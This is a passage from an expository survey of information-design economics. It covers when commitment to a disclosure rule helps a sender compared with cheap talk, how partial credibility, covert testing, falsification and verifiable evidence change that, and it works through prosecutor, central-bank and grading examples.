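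Now suppose that in some state the rule sends message m, but the sender would prefer the action that message m′ leads to. He could commit to a rule that instead sends m′ in that state with a small probability ε. The receiver would respond to each message as before, so the sender's payoff would rise by ε times the probability of the state times his gain from the switch. This is impossible, because the original rule was the best.

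In every state, then, the sender would choose the prescribed message even if he were not bound by the rule. The receiver expects this and responds as she would if he were bound, so the rule is a cheap-talk equilibrium. If he sends a message that the rule never uses, she can respond as she would to one that it does use.

The argument breaks down for the prosecutor with a prior of 0.3. His best partitional rule is full disclosure, under which the judge convicts only people she is certain are guilty. Because she would still convict if she were somewhat less certain, he can raise his payoff by implicating some innocent defendants as well. He can implicate up to three in seven of them, at which point the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. He would still like to implicate the other four, but she would stop convicting if he did, so commitment is valuable to him because it holds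 him to three.

This explains a third condition that Kamenica and Lin prove equivalent to the other two. Generically, commitment is valuable if and only if every optimal rule includes some message after which the receiver has more than one best action. A committed sender changes his rule to give in to each temptation as long as the receiver still follows his messages. If he stops while she still strictly prefers one action after every message, he has no temptations left for commitment to restrain. If he stops because she has become indifferent, he is still tempted to go further, and commitment restrains him.

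In the linear program, this means that the obedience constraint holds with equality for some recommendation he actually makes, as it does for "convict" when the prior is 0.3. When the prior is 0.7, the left side of the constraint for "convict" is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the judge strictly prefers to convict.

### Why cheap talk that matches persuasion needs no randomisation

Kamenica and Lin also show the converse. Generically, if cheap talk gives the sender the persuasion payoff, a partitional rule does too.

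If the receiver randomised between two actions after some message, she would have to be indifferent between them. The sender would have to be indifferent too, because he is already getting the most that any rule can give, and otherwise he would do better if she always chose the action he preferred. With two states, each party is indifferent at a single belief, and the two beliefs coincide only by accident. With three or more states, there are commonly beliefs at which both are indifferent, but the sender can then improve on his rule.

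Suppose that an estate agent is advising a buyer who will take either flat A or flat B, and that three states are equally likely:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's gain from choosing B over A | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent's gain if she chooses B over A | −1 | 2 | −1 |

With no further information, the buyer's and the agent's gains from B both average zero, so both are indifferent. Suppose the agent commits to sending message X in state 2, message Y in state 3, and either one with equal probability in state 1. After X, the probability of state 1 is one third and that of state 2 is two thirds. The buyer's expected gain from B is still zero after either message, but the agent's is 1 after X and −1 after Y. If the buyer chooses B after X and A after Y, the agent's average payoff is 0.5 higher than if he had said nothing. His best rule therefore cannot include a message that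 leaves both of them indifferent.

For almost all payoffs, the sender's own randomisation is unnecessary, because no two actions give him the same payoff in any state. He would mix between two messages in the same state only if they gave him the same payoff, so they must lead to the same action. Merging all such messages doesn't change what the receiver does, and it makes the rule partitional.

The same reasoning gives Kamenica and Lin's theorem that, generically, a sender would gain from commitment if his best cheap-talk equilibrium requires him to randomise. The converse is false. Without commitment, the prosecutor gets no convictions whether or not he randomises, yet commitment would raise his conviction rate by 60 percentage points.

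### How often commitment is worthless

Commitment is clearly worthless if the two parties want exactly the same thing, since he can simply tell her the truth, or exactly opposite things, since he then wants to tell her nothing. If those were the only cases, the test would be of little use. Kamenica and Lin therefore calculate the share of all payoff tables for which commitment is worthless. With n actions, the share is at least 1/nⁿ, whatever the prior and the number of states, and it converges to exactly 1/nⁿ as the number of states grows:

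| Receiver's actions | 1/nⁿ | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 25 |
| 3 | 1/27 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 1/256 | 0.4 |

We can derive the bound by sorting the states by the action the sender likes best in each. Suppose that he has one message per action and uses it to request that action. When the receiver hears a request for action a, she learns only that a is his favourite, and she complies if a is then also her best choice. Kamenica and Lin call the payoffs *felicitous* when she would comply with every request. The sender then gets his favourite action in every state through cheap talk, and commitment cannot improve on that.

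If we draw the receiver's payoffs at random, each of the n actions is equally likely to be her best choice given any set of states, so she complies with each request with probability 1/n. The requests concern separate sets of states, so she complies with all n with probability 1/nⁿ. The share can be higher than this because some actions may never be the sender's favourite, and the sender doesn't need to request those.

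With many states, requests of this kind are practically the only way for commitment to be worthless. For almost every pair of payoff tables, each action is then the one both parties like best in some state. The sender's best rule must lead to every action, because otherwise he could gain by occasionally revealing a state in which both parties want the missing one. If he can get the same payoff by cheap talk, he has a message for each action and picks his favourite in every state, so the payoffs are felicitous.

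When there are few states, the bound can be far too low. With two equally likely states and two actions, commitment is worthless for 27/32 (84 percent) of all payoff tables. Another 4/32 fit the courtroom pattern, in which the sender prefers the same action in both states and the receiver chooses the other action by default, but would choose the sender's favourite if she were sure of one of the states. In the last 1/32, the two parties want opposite actions in each state.

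Payoffs can be felicitous even when the parties have different aims. The prosecutor with a prior of 0.7 has felicitous payoffs, yet his judge convicts everyone and is wrong 30 percent of the time. If he shared her aims, he would tell her the truth and she would never be wrong.

These percentages describe random payoff tables, and real relationships are not random. A seller who wants a sale whatever the product's quality, for example, fits the courtroom pattern much better than a typical random table does. Still, the calculation shows that commitment is worthless for more than a few exceptional payoffs, at least when the receiver has few actions to choose from.

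### A large gain beside a small one

Commitment can be valuable even to a sender who cannot randomise. If the law allowed the prosecutor only partitional investigations, he would choose full disclosure, and commitment would still be worth 30 points to him.

The theorem also covers only whether each gain is zero, not how large it is. If the judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.99, the prosecutor's best rule convicts 0.3/0.99, or 30.3 percent, of defendants. Randomisation adds only 0.3 percentage points to what full disclosure gives him, while commitment is worth 30.3 points. Kamenica and Lin show by construction that a positive share of payoff tables produces a contrast as extreme as one likes.

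If the judge convicts only when she is certain, randomisation adds nothing, but commitment is still worth 30 points. This is one of the exceptions that the word "generically" excludes. After full disclosure, a judge who is sure of guilt is exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting, so she lacks the margin that the proof needs.

### Ties that the sender doesn't mind

The contrast can also go the other way. In an example from Kamenica and Lin, there are two equally likely states and three actions:

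| | Action a | Action b | Action c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's payoff in state 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Sender's payoff in state 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Receiver's payoff in state 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Receiver's payoff in state 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

Let p be the probability of state 2. The receiver takes a when p is below 1/3, b when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and c when it is higher. The sender's value function is continuous. It rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1/3, falls to 0 at p = 2/3 and rises to 1 at p = 1. At the prior of 1/2, he gets 0.5 whether he discloses everything or nothing. His best rule always sends a message m in state 1 and sends m half the time in state 2. This produces the posteriors 1/3 and 1 and gives him 1, which is 0.5 more than he gets without randomising.

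Commitment is worth nothing to the sender here. In equilibrium, the receiver is indifferent between a and b after message m and takes each half the time. In state 2 the sender gets 1 from either message, so he is willing to mix. In state 1 he gets 1 from m and −2 from the other message, so he sends m. His average payoff is 1, the same as with commitment.

This works because he is indifferent between a and b at p = 1/3, just as the receiver is. Her randomising does not change his payoff, so she can choose whatever odds keep him honest. Elliot Lipnowski proved in 2020 that the same is true whenever states and actions are finite and the value function is continuous. Kamenica and Lin point out that continuous value functions make up a zero share of the possibilities. Small changes to the payoffs in their example create small jumps in the value function. Commitment is then worth a little, but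 randomisation is still worth nearly 0.5.

Hancart extends Lipnowski's result to other problems in which one party commits to a mechanism and the other responds with one of finitely many strategies. Commitment is worthless in these problems if the first party's payoff does not jump as the mechanism varies around the best one. Hancart shows that this covers an earlier result by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, who found that commitment is worthless if the party who commits is indifferent among the other party's best replies.

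Kamenica and Lin's case and Lipnowski's are closely related. A sender has no use for commitment if his messages never leave the receiver indifferent, or if he doesn't mind what she does when she is. The prosecutor does mind, because an indifferent judge may acquit.

The part about a receiver who is never indifferent holds for all payoffs, not just generic ones. Suppose the adviser wants a foundation to fund either of two projects, and both are bad with probability 0.3, while each of the other states has probability 0.35. As in the last section, he can get a project funded every time by cheap talk, so commitment is worthless to him. But he has to name a project at random when both are bad. Without randomising, he could do no better than full disclosure, which gets a project funded 70 percent of the time. The foundation is never indifferent, because it believes the named project is good with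 probability 0.7, which is above its threshold of two thirds.

Kamenica and Lin show that their test is still valid for almost all senders with state-independent preferences. The adviser is an exception because two actions give him the same payoff. When no two actions give the sender the same payoff, commitment is worthless only if the sender can get the persuasion payoff by disclosing nothing.

### Infinitely many states or actions

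Both finiteness conditions matter. In the earlier example of a project whose quality was uniform between 0 and 1, the sender's best rule was partitional and won approval 60 percent of the time. Without commitment he would call every project good and get no approvals, so commitment raises his approval rate by 60 percentage points even though he has no need to randomise.

With a continuum of states, the sender can use fine differences between them instead of randomising. He needs to randomise if there are only five equally likely qualities (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). The best rule then recommends the top three every time and projects of quality 0.25 one time in three, which brings the average quality of recommended projects to exactly 0.7. This rule wins approval 66.7 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the best partitional rule.

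In both versions, the receiver is exactly indifferent when she approves. Checking for indifference therefore gives the right answer for both the five qualities and the continuum, while checking for randomisation gives it only for the five. Randomisation becomes less valuable as we divide quality more finely, because it affects only projects at the cutoff, but commitment remains worth about 60 points.

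In Crawford and Sobel's model of a biased expert, the state is uniform between 0 and 1 and the receiver can choose any action on a continuum. She wants her action to match the state, and the expert wants it to be higher by b. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and their own ideal. The expert's expected loss is b² plus the expected variance of the receiver's belief after his message, so if he could commit to a disclosure rule, he would reveal the state fully.

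Suppose b = 0.1. Without commitment, the most the expert can credibly convey is whether the state is above or below 0.3. The receiver chooses 0.65 if it is above and 0.15 if it is below. An expert who sees a state of exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between these choices, so he is indifferent between the two reports. His expected loss is 0.041, compared with 0.010 under commitment. Commitment is therefore valuable here even though the best rule involves no randomness.

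Kamenica and Lin isolate the role of the actions by reducing the model to two equally likely states, 0 and 1. If b is above one half, an expert who sees state 0 would rather have the receiver choose 1 than 0, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium. When the receiver can choose any number between 0 and 1, full disclosure is still the only optimal rule under commitment, and the test fails. When she must choose a multiple of 0.1, the test works again. The expert can leave her with a 5 percent probability of state 1 instead of revealing state 0 for certain. She is then indifferent between 0 and 0.1, and he gains if she chooses 0.1. With b = 0.75, he gains about 0.013 over full disclosure, while commitment is worth more than 0.25.

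Kamenica and Lin regard finite sets as the more realistic assumption and infinite ones mainly as a convenience. But in a model with a fine grid, the test can depend on a gain from randomisation that is too small to notice. It is then safer to check whether the receiver is indifferent between actions and whether the sender cares which one the receiver takes.

### What a grade cap implies about fairness

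Kamenica and Lin apply their result to schools. A student's attributes are *relevant* if they matter to employers or affect how much the school gains from placing the student, and *irrelevant* otherwise. A grading scheme is fair if students with the same relevant attributes always get the same grade. Each student applies to a different employer, who sees only that student's grade.

An unfair scheme can achieve anything that a random one can. Suppose that 30 percent of students are strong, and that employers offer a good job to anyone who is at least 50 percent likely to be strong. If the school only wants to place as many students as possible, it faces the prosecutor's problem, and its best scheme gives an A to every strong student and to three in seven of the others. The school can pick those three in seven by their birthdays instead of at random, and employers will learn exactly the same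 thing.

When professors may give whatever grades they like, the school is in effect a cheap-talk sender. A school that announced an exact grading scheme and stuck to it would have full commitment. Many schools fall between these extremes. The University of Chicago Law School fixes the share of students who receive grades in each narrow range, and the university's Booth School of Business caps the average grade in a course at B+.

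No such policy can give a school more than full commitment would. So if a school strictly gains from a curve or a cap, it would also gain from full commitment, which generically means that its ideal scheme is unfair. A school whose ideal scheme is fair gains nothing from a grading policy, because employers can believe the grades its professors choose freely.

The conclusion is about the scheme the school would choose if it could commit to any scheme, which may not be the one it uses under a curve. Kamenica and Lin partly close this gap for cases where states and actions have a natural order and the school gains more from moving a student to a better job when the student is better. In these cases, for almost all employer preferences, a school that gains from committing to a curve prefers an unfair scheme even among those that satisfy the curve. Whether this is true for other school preferences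 is an open question.

Schools may also have reasons for a cap that the model leaves out. Kamenica and Lin treat the school and its professors as one party, but professors may inflate grades to avoid complaints, and a cap can restrain them. A grading policy can also help everyone agree on what a grade means, and stricter grading may make students work harder. A cap adopted for any of these reasons is not evidence of whether the school would like to grade unfairly.

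The result also requires finitely many relevant attributes. If ability varies continuously, an optimal scheme for the school is to give an A to everyone above a cutoff, just as the sender in the uniform example recommended every project above 0.4. This scheme is fair, and the school still gains from committing to it, since it would otherwise be tempted to lower the cutoff. If ability comes in many fine levels, the best scheme is unfair only to students at the cutoff level, some of whom get an A while others do not.

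## How much the sender loses when the rule can be overridden

Many institutions fall between full commitment and cheap talk. A government may publish the method its statistics office will use and still sometimes interfere before the figures come out. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, model such cases with a single number, the sender's credibility χ. A sender whose preferences don't depend on the state announces a disclosure rule. With probability χ the message comes from that rule, and with probability 1 − χ the sender learns the state and sends whatever message he likes. The receiver knows χ and sees the rule and the message, but she can't tell whether he interfered. The model is Bayesian persuasion when χ = 1 and cheap talk when χ = 0.

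### A central bank under pressure

In the paper's main example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and p is the probability the firm assigns to the economy being good.

| Firm's choice | Profit if good | Profit if bad | Best for the firm when p is | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large investment | 1 | −1 | 3/4 or more | 2 |
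| Small investment | 3/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 to 3/4 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1/4 or less | 0 |

The leader commissions a report from the central bank. If the bank is fully credible, the concave envelope gives the best rule, under which the report is correct with probability 3/4 in either state of the economy. The firm's belief that the economy is good becomes 3/4 after a "good" report and 1/4 after a "bad" one, so it makes a large investment half the time and a small one otherwise. The leader's expected payoff is 3/2.

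Suppose that credibility is 2/3 and the leader commissions the same report. If the firm made a large investment after "good", he would send "good" every time he interfered. The firm would then hear "good" with probability 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 = 5/6 in a good economy and 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 = 1/2 in a bad one. After hearing "good", it would believe the economy is good with probability only 5/8, which is too low for a large investment. The leader's payoff is therefore 1, the same as with no report.

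The leader can do better by commissioning a report that reveals whether the economy is good or bad. The firm hears "good" every time the economy is good. It also hears "good" one time in three when the economy is bad, because the leader interferes. After hearing "good", the firm believes the economy is good with probability 3/4, so it makes a large investment. It hears "good" two-thirds of the time and invests nothing otherwise, so the leader's expected payoff is 4/3.

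The firm is better off with the less credible bank. After "good", its belief is 3/4 and it earns an average of 2 × 3/4 − 1 = 1/2 from a large investment. After "bad", it earns nothing at either credibility, since a small investment only breaks even at a belief of 1/4. Its average profit is therefore half the probability of "good". This profit is 1/4 at full credibility and 1/3 at credibility 2/3. With no report, the firm would make a small investment and earn 1/4, the same as at full credibility. "Good" is more frequent at the lower credibility because "bad" lowers the firm's belief to 0 instead of 1/4, and the firm's beliefs must still average 1/2.

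### Two kinds of message

Lipnowski and colleagues find the sender's best payoff at every level of credibility by dividing the messages into two groups. When the sender interferes, he sends only the messages that give him the highest payoff, which we can call his favourite messages. All other messages come only from the official rule. Let q be the probability of a favourite message, h the receiver's average posterior after a favourite message, and l her average posterior after any other message.

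1. The favourite messages all pay the sender the same, as in cheap talk. They therefore pay at most Q(h), the height of the quasiconcave envelope at h.
2. The other messages can pay different amounts, as in persuasion, because the sender doesn't choose them after learning the state. But none can pay more than a favourite message, or he would send it when he interfered. To find the most they can pay on average, we lower every part of the value function that exceeds Q(h) to Q(h), draw the concave envelope of the result, and read off its height at l.
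3. The posteriors must average to the prior, so qh + (1 − q)l = μ₀.
4. In each state ω, favourite messages must be at least as frequent as interference, so q h(ω) ≥ (1 − χ) μ₀(ω).

The sender's payoff is at most q times the first bound plus (1 − q) times the second. By the theorem, his best equilibrium payoff is the maximum of this expression over all q, h and l that meet the last two conditions. The equilibrium that achieves it combines a cheap-talk solution for the favourite messages with a persuasion solution for the rest.

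In the central-bank example, the value function never falls as p rises, so it is its own quasiconcave envelope. If h is below 3/4, favourite messages give the leader a payoff of at most 1. The cap then removes the top step of the value function, so no other message can give him more than 1 either. To do better he needs an h of at least 3/4, and 3/4 is the best choice because it lets favourite messages be sent most often.

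The probability that the economy is bad and the leader interferes is (1 − χ)/2. At h = 3/4, a quarter of favourite messages come from a bad economy, so condition 4 requires q/4 ≥ (1 − χ)/2, or q ≥ 2(1 − χ). But q can't exceed 2/3, because the beliefs must average 1/2 and l can't be below 0. Both limits on q can hold only if χ is at least 2/3.

The sender's payoff is 3/2 for any q up to 1/2, and above that it is 2 − q. The lower limit on q, 2(1 − χ), therefore doesn't reduce his payoff as long as it is at most 1/2, which means that χ is at least 3/4. When χ is between 2/3 and 3/4, he chooses the smallest q allowed, and his payoff is 2 − 2(1 − χ) = 2χ.

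| Credibility | Firm's belief is 3/4 | Firm's belief is 1/4 | Firm's belief is 0 | Leader's payoff | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| 2/3 | 67% | 0% | 33% | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Below 2/3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.25 |

In the last row the firm learns nothing, keeps its belief of 1/2 and makes a small investment.

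The leader loses nothing as long as his credibility is at least 3/4, because he can design the report to compensate for his own interference. At 3/4, he commissions a report that never calls a bad economy good and calls a good one good two-thirds of the time. His interference then adds the false good news that he would otherwise have put in the report.

### When interference is harmless and when it is ruinous

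The prosecutor, whose best rule implicates three in seven innocent defendants, can compensate in the same way. If his credibility is 80 percent, he can announce a rule that implicates only two in seven. The rule then implicates 0.8 × 2/7, or 23 percent, of the innocent, and his interference implicates another 20 percent. The total is 43 percent, or three in seven, so the judge still convicts 60 percent of defendants.

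This works as long as he interferes in at most three-sevenths of cases, meaning a credibility of at least 4/7. At that limit, the announced rule has to be completely truthful. If he interferes any more often, the judge knows that most of the defendants he implicates are innocent, so she acquits everyone and his conviction rate falls from 60 percent to zero.

The prosecutor can afford to interfere only as often as his best rule would implicate an innocent defendant. A stricter judge leaves him less room:

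| Judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least | Conviction rate with full commitment | Lowest credibility that preserves it | Conviction rate below that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 57.1% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 33.3% | 95.2% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 30.3% | 99.6% | 0% |
| 1 | 30% | 100% | 0% |

Lipnowski and colleagues prove that such collapses are common. Unless a receiver who knew the state would always give the sender his highest possible payoff, there is some prior and some level of credibility at which a small loss of credibility causes a sudden drop in the sender's payoff. That exception is also the only case in which commitment is worthless at every prior.

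The sender's payoff rarely collapses as soon as credibility falls below full, as it does in the last row. They show that this can't happen if, for every state, some belief that doesn't rule that state out still leads the receiver to take the sender's favourite action. The judge in the last row fails this test because she convicts only if she has ruled out innocence. The judge in the row above passes it, but a prosecutor with 99 percent credibility would do equally badly with either judge.

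Those results assume that the sender gets his best equilibrium. A sender who can't fully control his own institution may not be able to choose the equilibrium either. In *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, Lipnowski and colleagues show that this matters little when credibility is nearly full. With finitely many states and actions, and for almost all receiver payoffs, even the sender's worst equilibrium payoff approaches the persuasion payoff as χ approaches 1.

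Their third general result from the weak-institutions model is that lower credibility can help the receiver. It can help the firm, though never the judge, because a fully credible leader withholds some bad news and a fully credible prosecutor does not. Each of the prosecutor's messages either reveals the state or gets him his favourite action, so he has no bad news left to disclose. The leader's "bad" report leaves the firm with a belief of 1/4, so the firm still lacks information it could use. When the leader's credibility falls far enough, he has to release that information to keep "good" believable. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that, apart from exact ties in the receiver's payoffs, if a sender's best rule would hide bad news in this way for some prior over two states, then there are a prior and two levels of credibility such that the receiver does strictly better at the lower one.

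Credibility may also depend on the state. An autocrat, for example, may be more likely to control the media when the country is rich in resources. The theorem still holds if condition 4 uses a separate χ for each state. For the prosecutor, only interference in innocent defendants' cases matters, because his rule already implicates every guilty defendant. The sender's best payoff is the same whether he learns before or after announcing the rule that he can interfere. The model takes χ as given and leaves out how a sender might earn credibility, for instance through reputation or because lying is costly. Fréchette and colleagues tested the version with two states and two actions in the laboratory.

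### Senders who care about the state

In 2021, Daehong Min studied partial credibility for senders whose payoffs may depend on the state. The receiver again sees the announced rule and the message but not whether the rule produced the message. According to Lipnowski and colleagues, Min found that more credibility never hurts the sender, and that in Crawford and Sobel's model of a biased expert, both sender and receiver are strictly better off with some credibility than with none.

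An expert with a bias of 0.1 and no commitment can convey only whether the state is above or below 0.3. His expected loss is 0.041 and the receiver's is 0.031. Suppose he announces a rule that reports whether the state is above or below 0.5, and the rule binds half the time. When it doesn't bind, he reports "high" for any state above about 0.37. The receiver chooses about 0.71 after "high" and 0.22 after "low". The expert's expected loss falls to 0.034 and the receiver's to 0.024, because even partial commitment moves the dividing line closer to the middle, where it is more informative.

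Another way to weaken commitment is to hold the sender to his choice of test but not to reporting the results in full. In Lyu and Suen's model, the sender publicly commits to a test, sees the result privately and then says what he likes. Committing to the test gains him nothing over cheap talk if his preferences don't depend on the state, but if they do, he can gain by limiting what he learns.

The biased expert gains a great deal from committing to learn less. Suppose he learns only which fifth of the interval from 0 to 1 contains the state. If it is the lowest fifth, he expects a state of 0.1 and would like the receiver to choose 0.2. She chooses 0.1 if he reports the lowest fifth and 0.3 if he reports the next one. Both are equally far from 0.2, so he is willing to tell the truth, as he is for the other fifths. His expected loss is 0.013, close to the 0.010 he would get with full commitment.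 If he knew the state exactly, he would be tempted to exaggerate when it was near the top of its fifth.

### A test that the receiver does not see

The sender might instead choose his test in secret but be unable to lie freely about the result. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) gives an example in which the prior probability of a good state is 1/4. The sender gets 0 if the receiver's posterior is below 0.4, 1 if it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and 3 if it is 0.8 or more. He can always stay silent, and if his own posterior is at least 0.5, he can prove that it is.

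With full commitment, the sender would choose a test that leads to a posterior of 0 or 0.8, and his expected payoff would be 3 × 0.25/0.8, or about 0.94. But if the receiver expected that test, he could secretly run an easier one that led to 0 or 0.5 and gave him the same proof to show 50 percent of the time instead of 31 percent. Since she can't see the test, she assumes the least favourable result that the proof allows, a posterior of 0.5. He therefore runs the easier test, and his expected payoff is only 0.5.

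The sender would do better if he could also prove a posterior of at least 0.9. He would then use a test that led to a posterior of 0 or 0.9 and get about 0.83. Escudé shows that a sender who always prefers the receiver to have a higher posterior loses nothing from secrecy if, for every result he might obtain, he can prove that his posterior is at least its actual value. If he can prove only that the state is certainly good, he learns the state and reveals it. This is best for a receiver who values information, and in this example it gives the sender 0.75.

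### Choosing the rule after learning the state

A prosecutor may already know whether the defendant is guilty when deciding which tests to order. Koessler and Skreta (2022), in *Informed Information Design*, study a sender who learns the state first and can then commit to any disclosure rule. The receiver sees the rule and the message. She may also learn from his choice of rule, since a prosecutor who orders a test that rarely clears anyone may know that the defendant is innocent. Koessler and Skreta credit Eduardo Perez-Richet's *Interim Bayesian Persuasion* (2014) as the pioneering paper on this question. That paper limits the sender's choice of rules and has two states and two actions.

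In Koessler and Skreta's version of the courtroom, the prior probability of guilt is 1/6. The judge acquits if her posterior is below 1/3, imposes a 20-year sentence if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and imposes a 30-year sentence if it is higher. The prosecutor's payoffs from these outcomes are 0, 2 and 3. If he chooses the rule before learning the state, his best rule leads to a posterior of 0 or 1/3 with equal probability, and his average payoff is 1.

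A prosecutor who knows that the defendant is guilty has no reason to settle for this rule. It gets him a 20-year sentence, while a test that reveals the truth would get him a 30-year one. Any rule that survives this temptation must give him 3 when the defendant is guilty. The best such rule leads to a posterior of 2/3 with probability 1/4 and to 0 otherwise:

| | Defendant guilty | Defendant innocent | Average |
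|---|---|---|---|
| Rule chosen before learning the state | 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Rule chosen after learning the state | 3 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

Knowing the state in advance therefore costs the prosecutor a quarter of his average payoff, although it benefits him when the defendant is guilty.

This answer depends on how the judge interprets a rule that she didn't expect. If she took every unexpected rule as proof of innocence and ignored its results, the prosecutor would have no reason to depart from the rule that gives him 1, or even from one that gives him nothing. Koessler and Skreta consider such beliefs unreasonable. They call a rule interim optimal if no other rule, paired with any belief about the state, would make the sender strictly better off in every state that the belief allows. They prove that such a rule always exists and is an equilibrium of the game.

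With only two actions, as in the original courtroom, the prosecutor loses nothing by knowing the state. His best rule already gets every guilty defendant convicted, and he can't do better than that. Koessler and Skreta show that the same is true for any sender with state-independent preferences who faces a single receiver with two actions. The think tank that recommends reforms also loses nothing, because its best committed rule gives it at least as much in each state as revealing the truth would.

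The loss can be much larger when the sender cares about the state. In one of their examples, the receiver wants action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in state 0. The sender wants the opposite, and gets 3 from action 1 in state 1 and 1 from action 2 in state 0. State 1 has a prior probability of 3/4. A sender who commits in advance gets 0.75 on average. A sender who already knows the state can't sustain that rule in any equilibrium, because in at least one of the states he would rather say nothing, however the receiver responds to silence. The only interim optimal outcome is no disclosure, which gives him 0.25 on average.

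### Faking what goes into the test

A test can also fail because someone tampers with what it measures. Some car manufacturers have fitted devices that lowered a vehicle's emissions only during testing. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, ask how a regulator should design a test when this can happen. In their model, a designer who shares the receiver's interests commits to the test, rather than the party who wants to persuade. That party, an agent who wants approval, can secretly make one state look like another at a cost. The receiver sees the test and its result but not whether the agent falsified anything.

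If falsification is free, the test is worthless, because every agent will imitate whichever state has the best chance of approval. Otherwise the designer can set the passing mark above the true standard. Suppose that the state is uniform between −3 and 2, the receiver wants to approve only states of 0 or more, and approval is worth 1 to the agent. Faking a state a distance d away costs c × d/(1 + d). When c is 2, the designer can set the mark at 1. Reaching it from state 0 costs exactly 1, so every agent with a state between 0 and 1 is willing to falsify. For agents with negative states, reaching the mark costs more than approval is worth. The receiver therefore approves exactly the states she wants to approve, although those between 0 and 1 pass by falsifying.

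When falsification is cheaper, the highest possible mark isn't enough to deter every agent with a negative state. The best test gives some of them a small chance of passing honestly, so that cheating isn't worth the cost. If it is cheaper still, the test must also fail some agents who meet the standard. Applying Perez-Richet and Skreta's formula to the example gives:

| Cost scale c | Passing mark | Good states approved | Bad states approved | Receiver's payoff | Agent's payoff |
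|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None works | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 3.7% | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 1.25 | 2 | 100% | 4.6% | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 100% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Falsification impossible | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A higher falsification cost c never hurts the receiver, but it sometimes hurts the agent. At c = 1.5, the receiver approves all the good states and no others, which is her best possible outcome. The agent wins approval 40 percent of the time, but falsification costs use up two-thirds of the value he gets from it. He would be better off if c were either slightly lower or considerably higher.

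Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that, under their assumptions about costs, every optimal test leads some agents who meet the standard to falsify. If the receiver can observe how much falsification occurs, the designer can improve the test by adding grades that lose their value as falsification increases. When falsification is free, a test can give the receiver useful information only through such detection.

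## Ways to make a disclosure rule binding

The last section took the sender's credibility as fixed. A sender with too little credibility can bind himself to his rule in other ways, such as through evidence he cannot forge, published statistics, customers who remember his past conduct, a conscience or a contract. These devices prevent different departures from the rule, so one that works for a prosecutor can be useless to a car dealer.

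### Evidence the receiver can check

A prosecutor who can hide test results but not forge them still gets his 60 percent conviction rate if the judge knows which tests he ran. He may get less if the tests are private. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) assumes that every test is private and finds that the sender can often still get the full persuasion payoff.

In their model, the sender can always run at least one test, and a random draw that only he sees sets the maximum. He designs all the tests before seeing any results, then chooses which results to show. The receiver sees only those results and the design of the tests that produced them.

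Suppose the prosecutor is equally likely to be able to run a test once or twice. A test that matches three in seven innocent defendants no longer works, because a second try would produce more false matches and the judge would stop convicting. He can instead use a test that matches every guilty defendant and 32 percent of innocent ones, run it as often as he can, and show a match if he gets one. He then gets a match for 32 percent of innocent defendants with one try and 54 percent with two, an average of three in seven. If the judge knew he had only one try, a match would put the probability of guilt at 0.57. Because he may have had a second try she did not see, she puts it at 0.5, which is still enough for her to convict. If he shows her the result of any other test, she acquits.

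That last response looks unreasonable if the other test proves guilt beyond doubt, so Arieli and Stewart also consider receivers who must accept conclusive evidence. The prosecutor still gets a conviction 60 percent of the time, because his rule already convicts every guilty defendant and proof of guilt would gain him nothing. The leader who wants a firm to invest, however, could gain from proof. Under his best report, the firm makes only a small investment in a quarter of good economies, and in those cases proof that the economy is good would get him a large one.

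If the sender's preferences depend on the state, the result requires a *punishing action*, which the receiver is willing to take under some belief and which the sender likes no better, in any state, than the actions his best rule leads to. Arieli and Stewart give an example with no such action. The sender gets 1 from action 0 in either state, while action 1 gives him slightly more than 5/3 in state 0 and slightly more than 2/3 in state 1. His best rule leads to action 1 always in state 1 and half the time in state 0. Silence must lead to action 0, since otherwise a sender who knew the state was 0 would always keep quiet. But then a sender with a spare test can use it to learn the state and say nothing in state 1, where he prefers action 0. When he is equally likely to have one test or two, the best rule cannot be sustained.

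The sender may also sometimes be unable to test. If his preferences do not depend on the state, Arieli and Stewart show that he still gets the full payoff if and only if, in every state, the probability of having no test is at most the probability that his best rule leads to his least favourite action. The prosecutor's best rule never acquits a guilty defendant, so any chance of having no test lowers his payoff. If he has no test 5 percent of the time, he convicts at most 57 percent of defendants.

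Some senders already know the state and can prove facts about it. Arieli and Stewart report a result by Titova and Zhang (2025) for such senders when their preferences do not depend on the state. The sender can reach the persuasion payoff exactly when some best rule is partitional, meaning that each state always leads to the same message, and he would not gain by proving the state outright. When there are only two kinds of defendant, the prosecutor's best rule randomises, so he gets only 30 percent. The sender whose project has a quality between 0 and 1 meets both conditions. He proves that the quality is at least 0.4 whenever it is, the receiver approves, and he gets the full 60 percent.

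### Publishing how often each message appears

Many receivers cannot see how a message was produced but can see how often each message appears, as when universities publish their grade distributions. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) study a sender who can secretly depart from his rule in any way that leaves these frequencies unchanged. If the frequencies change, the receiver can treat the messages as uninformative. They call a rule credible if no hidden departure would benefit the sender.

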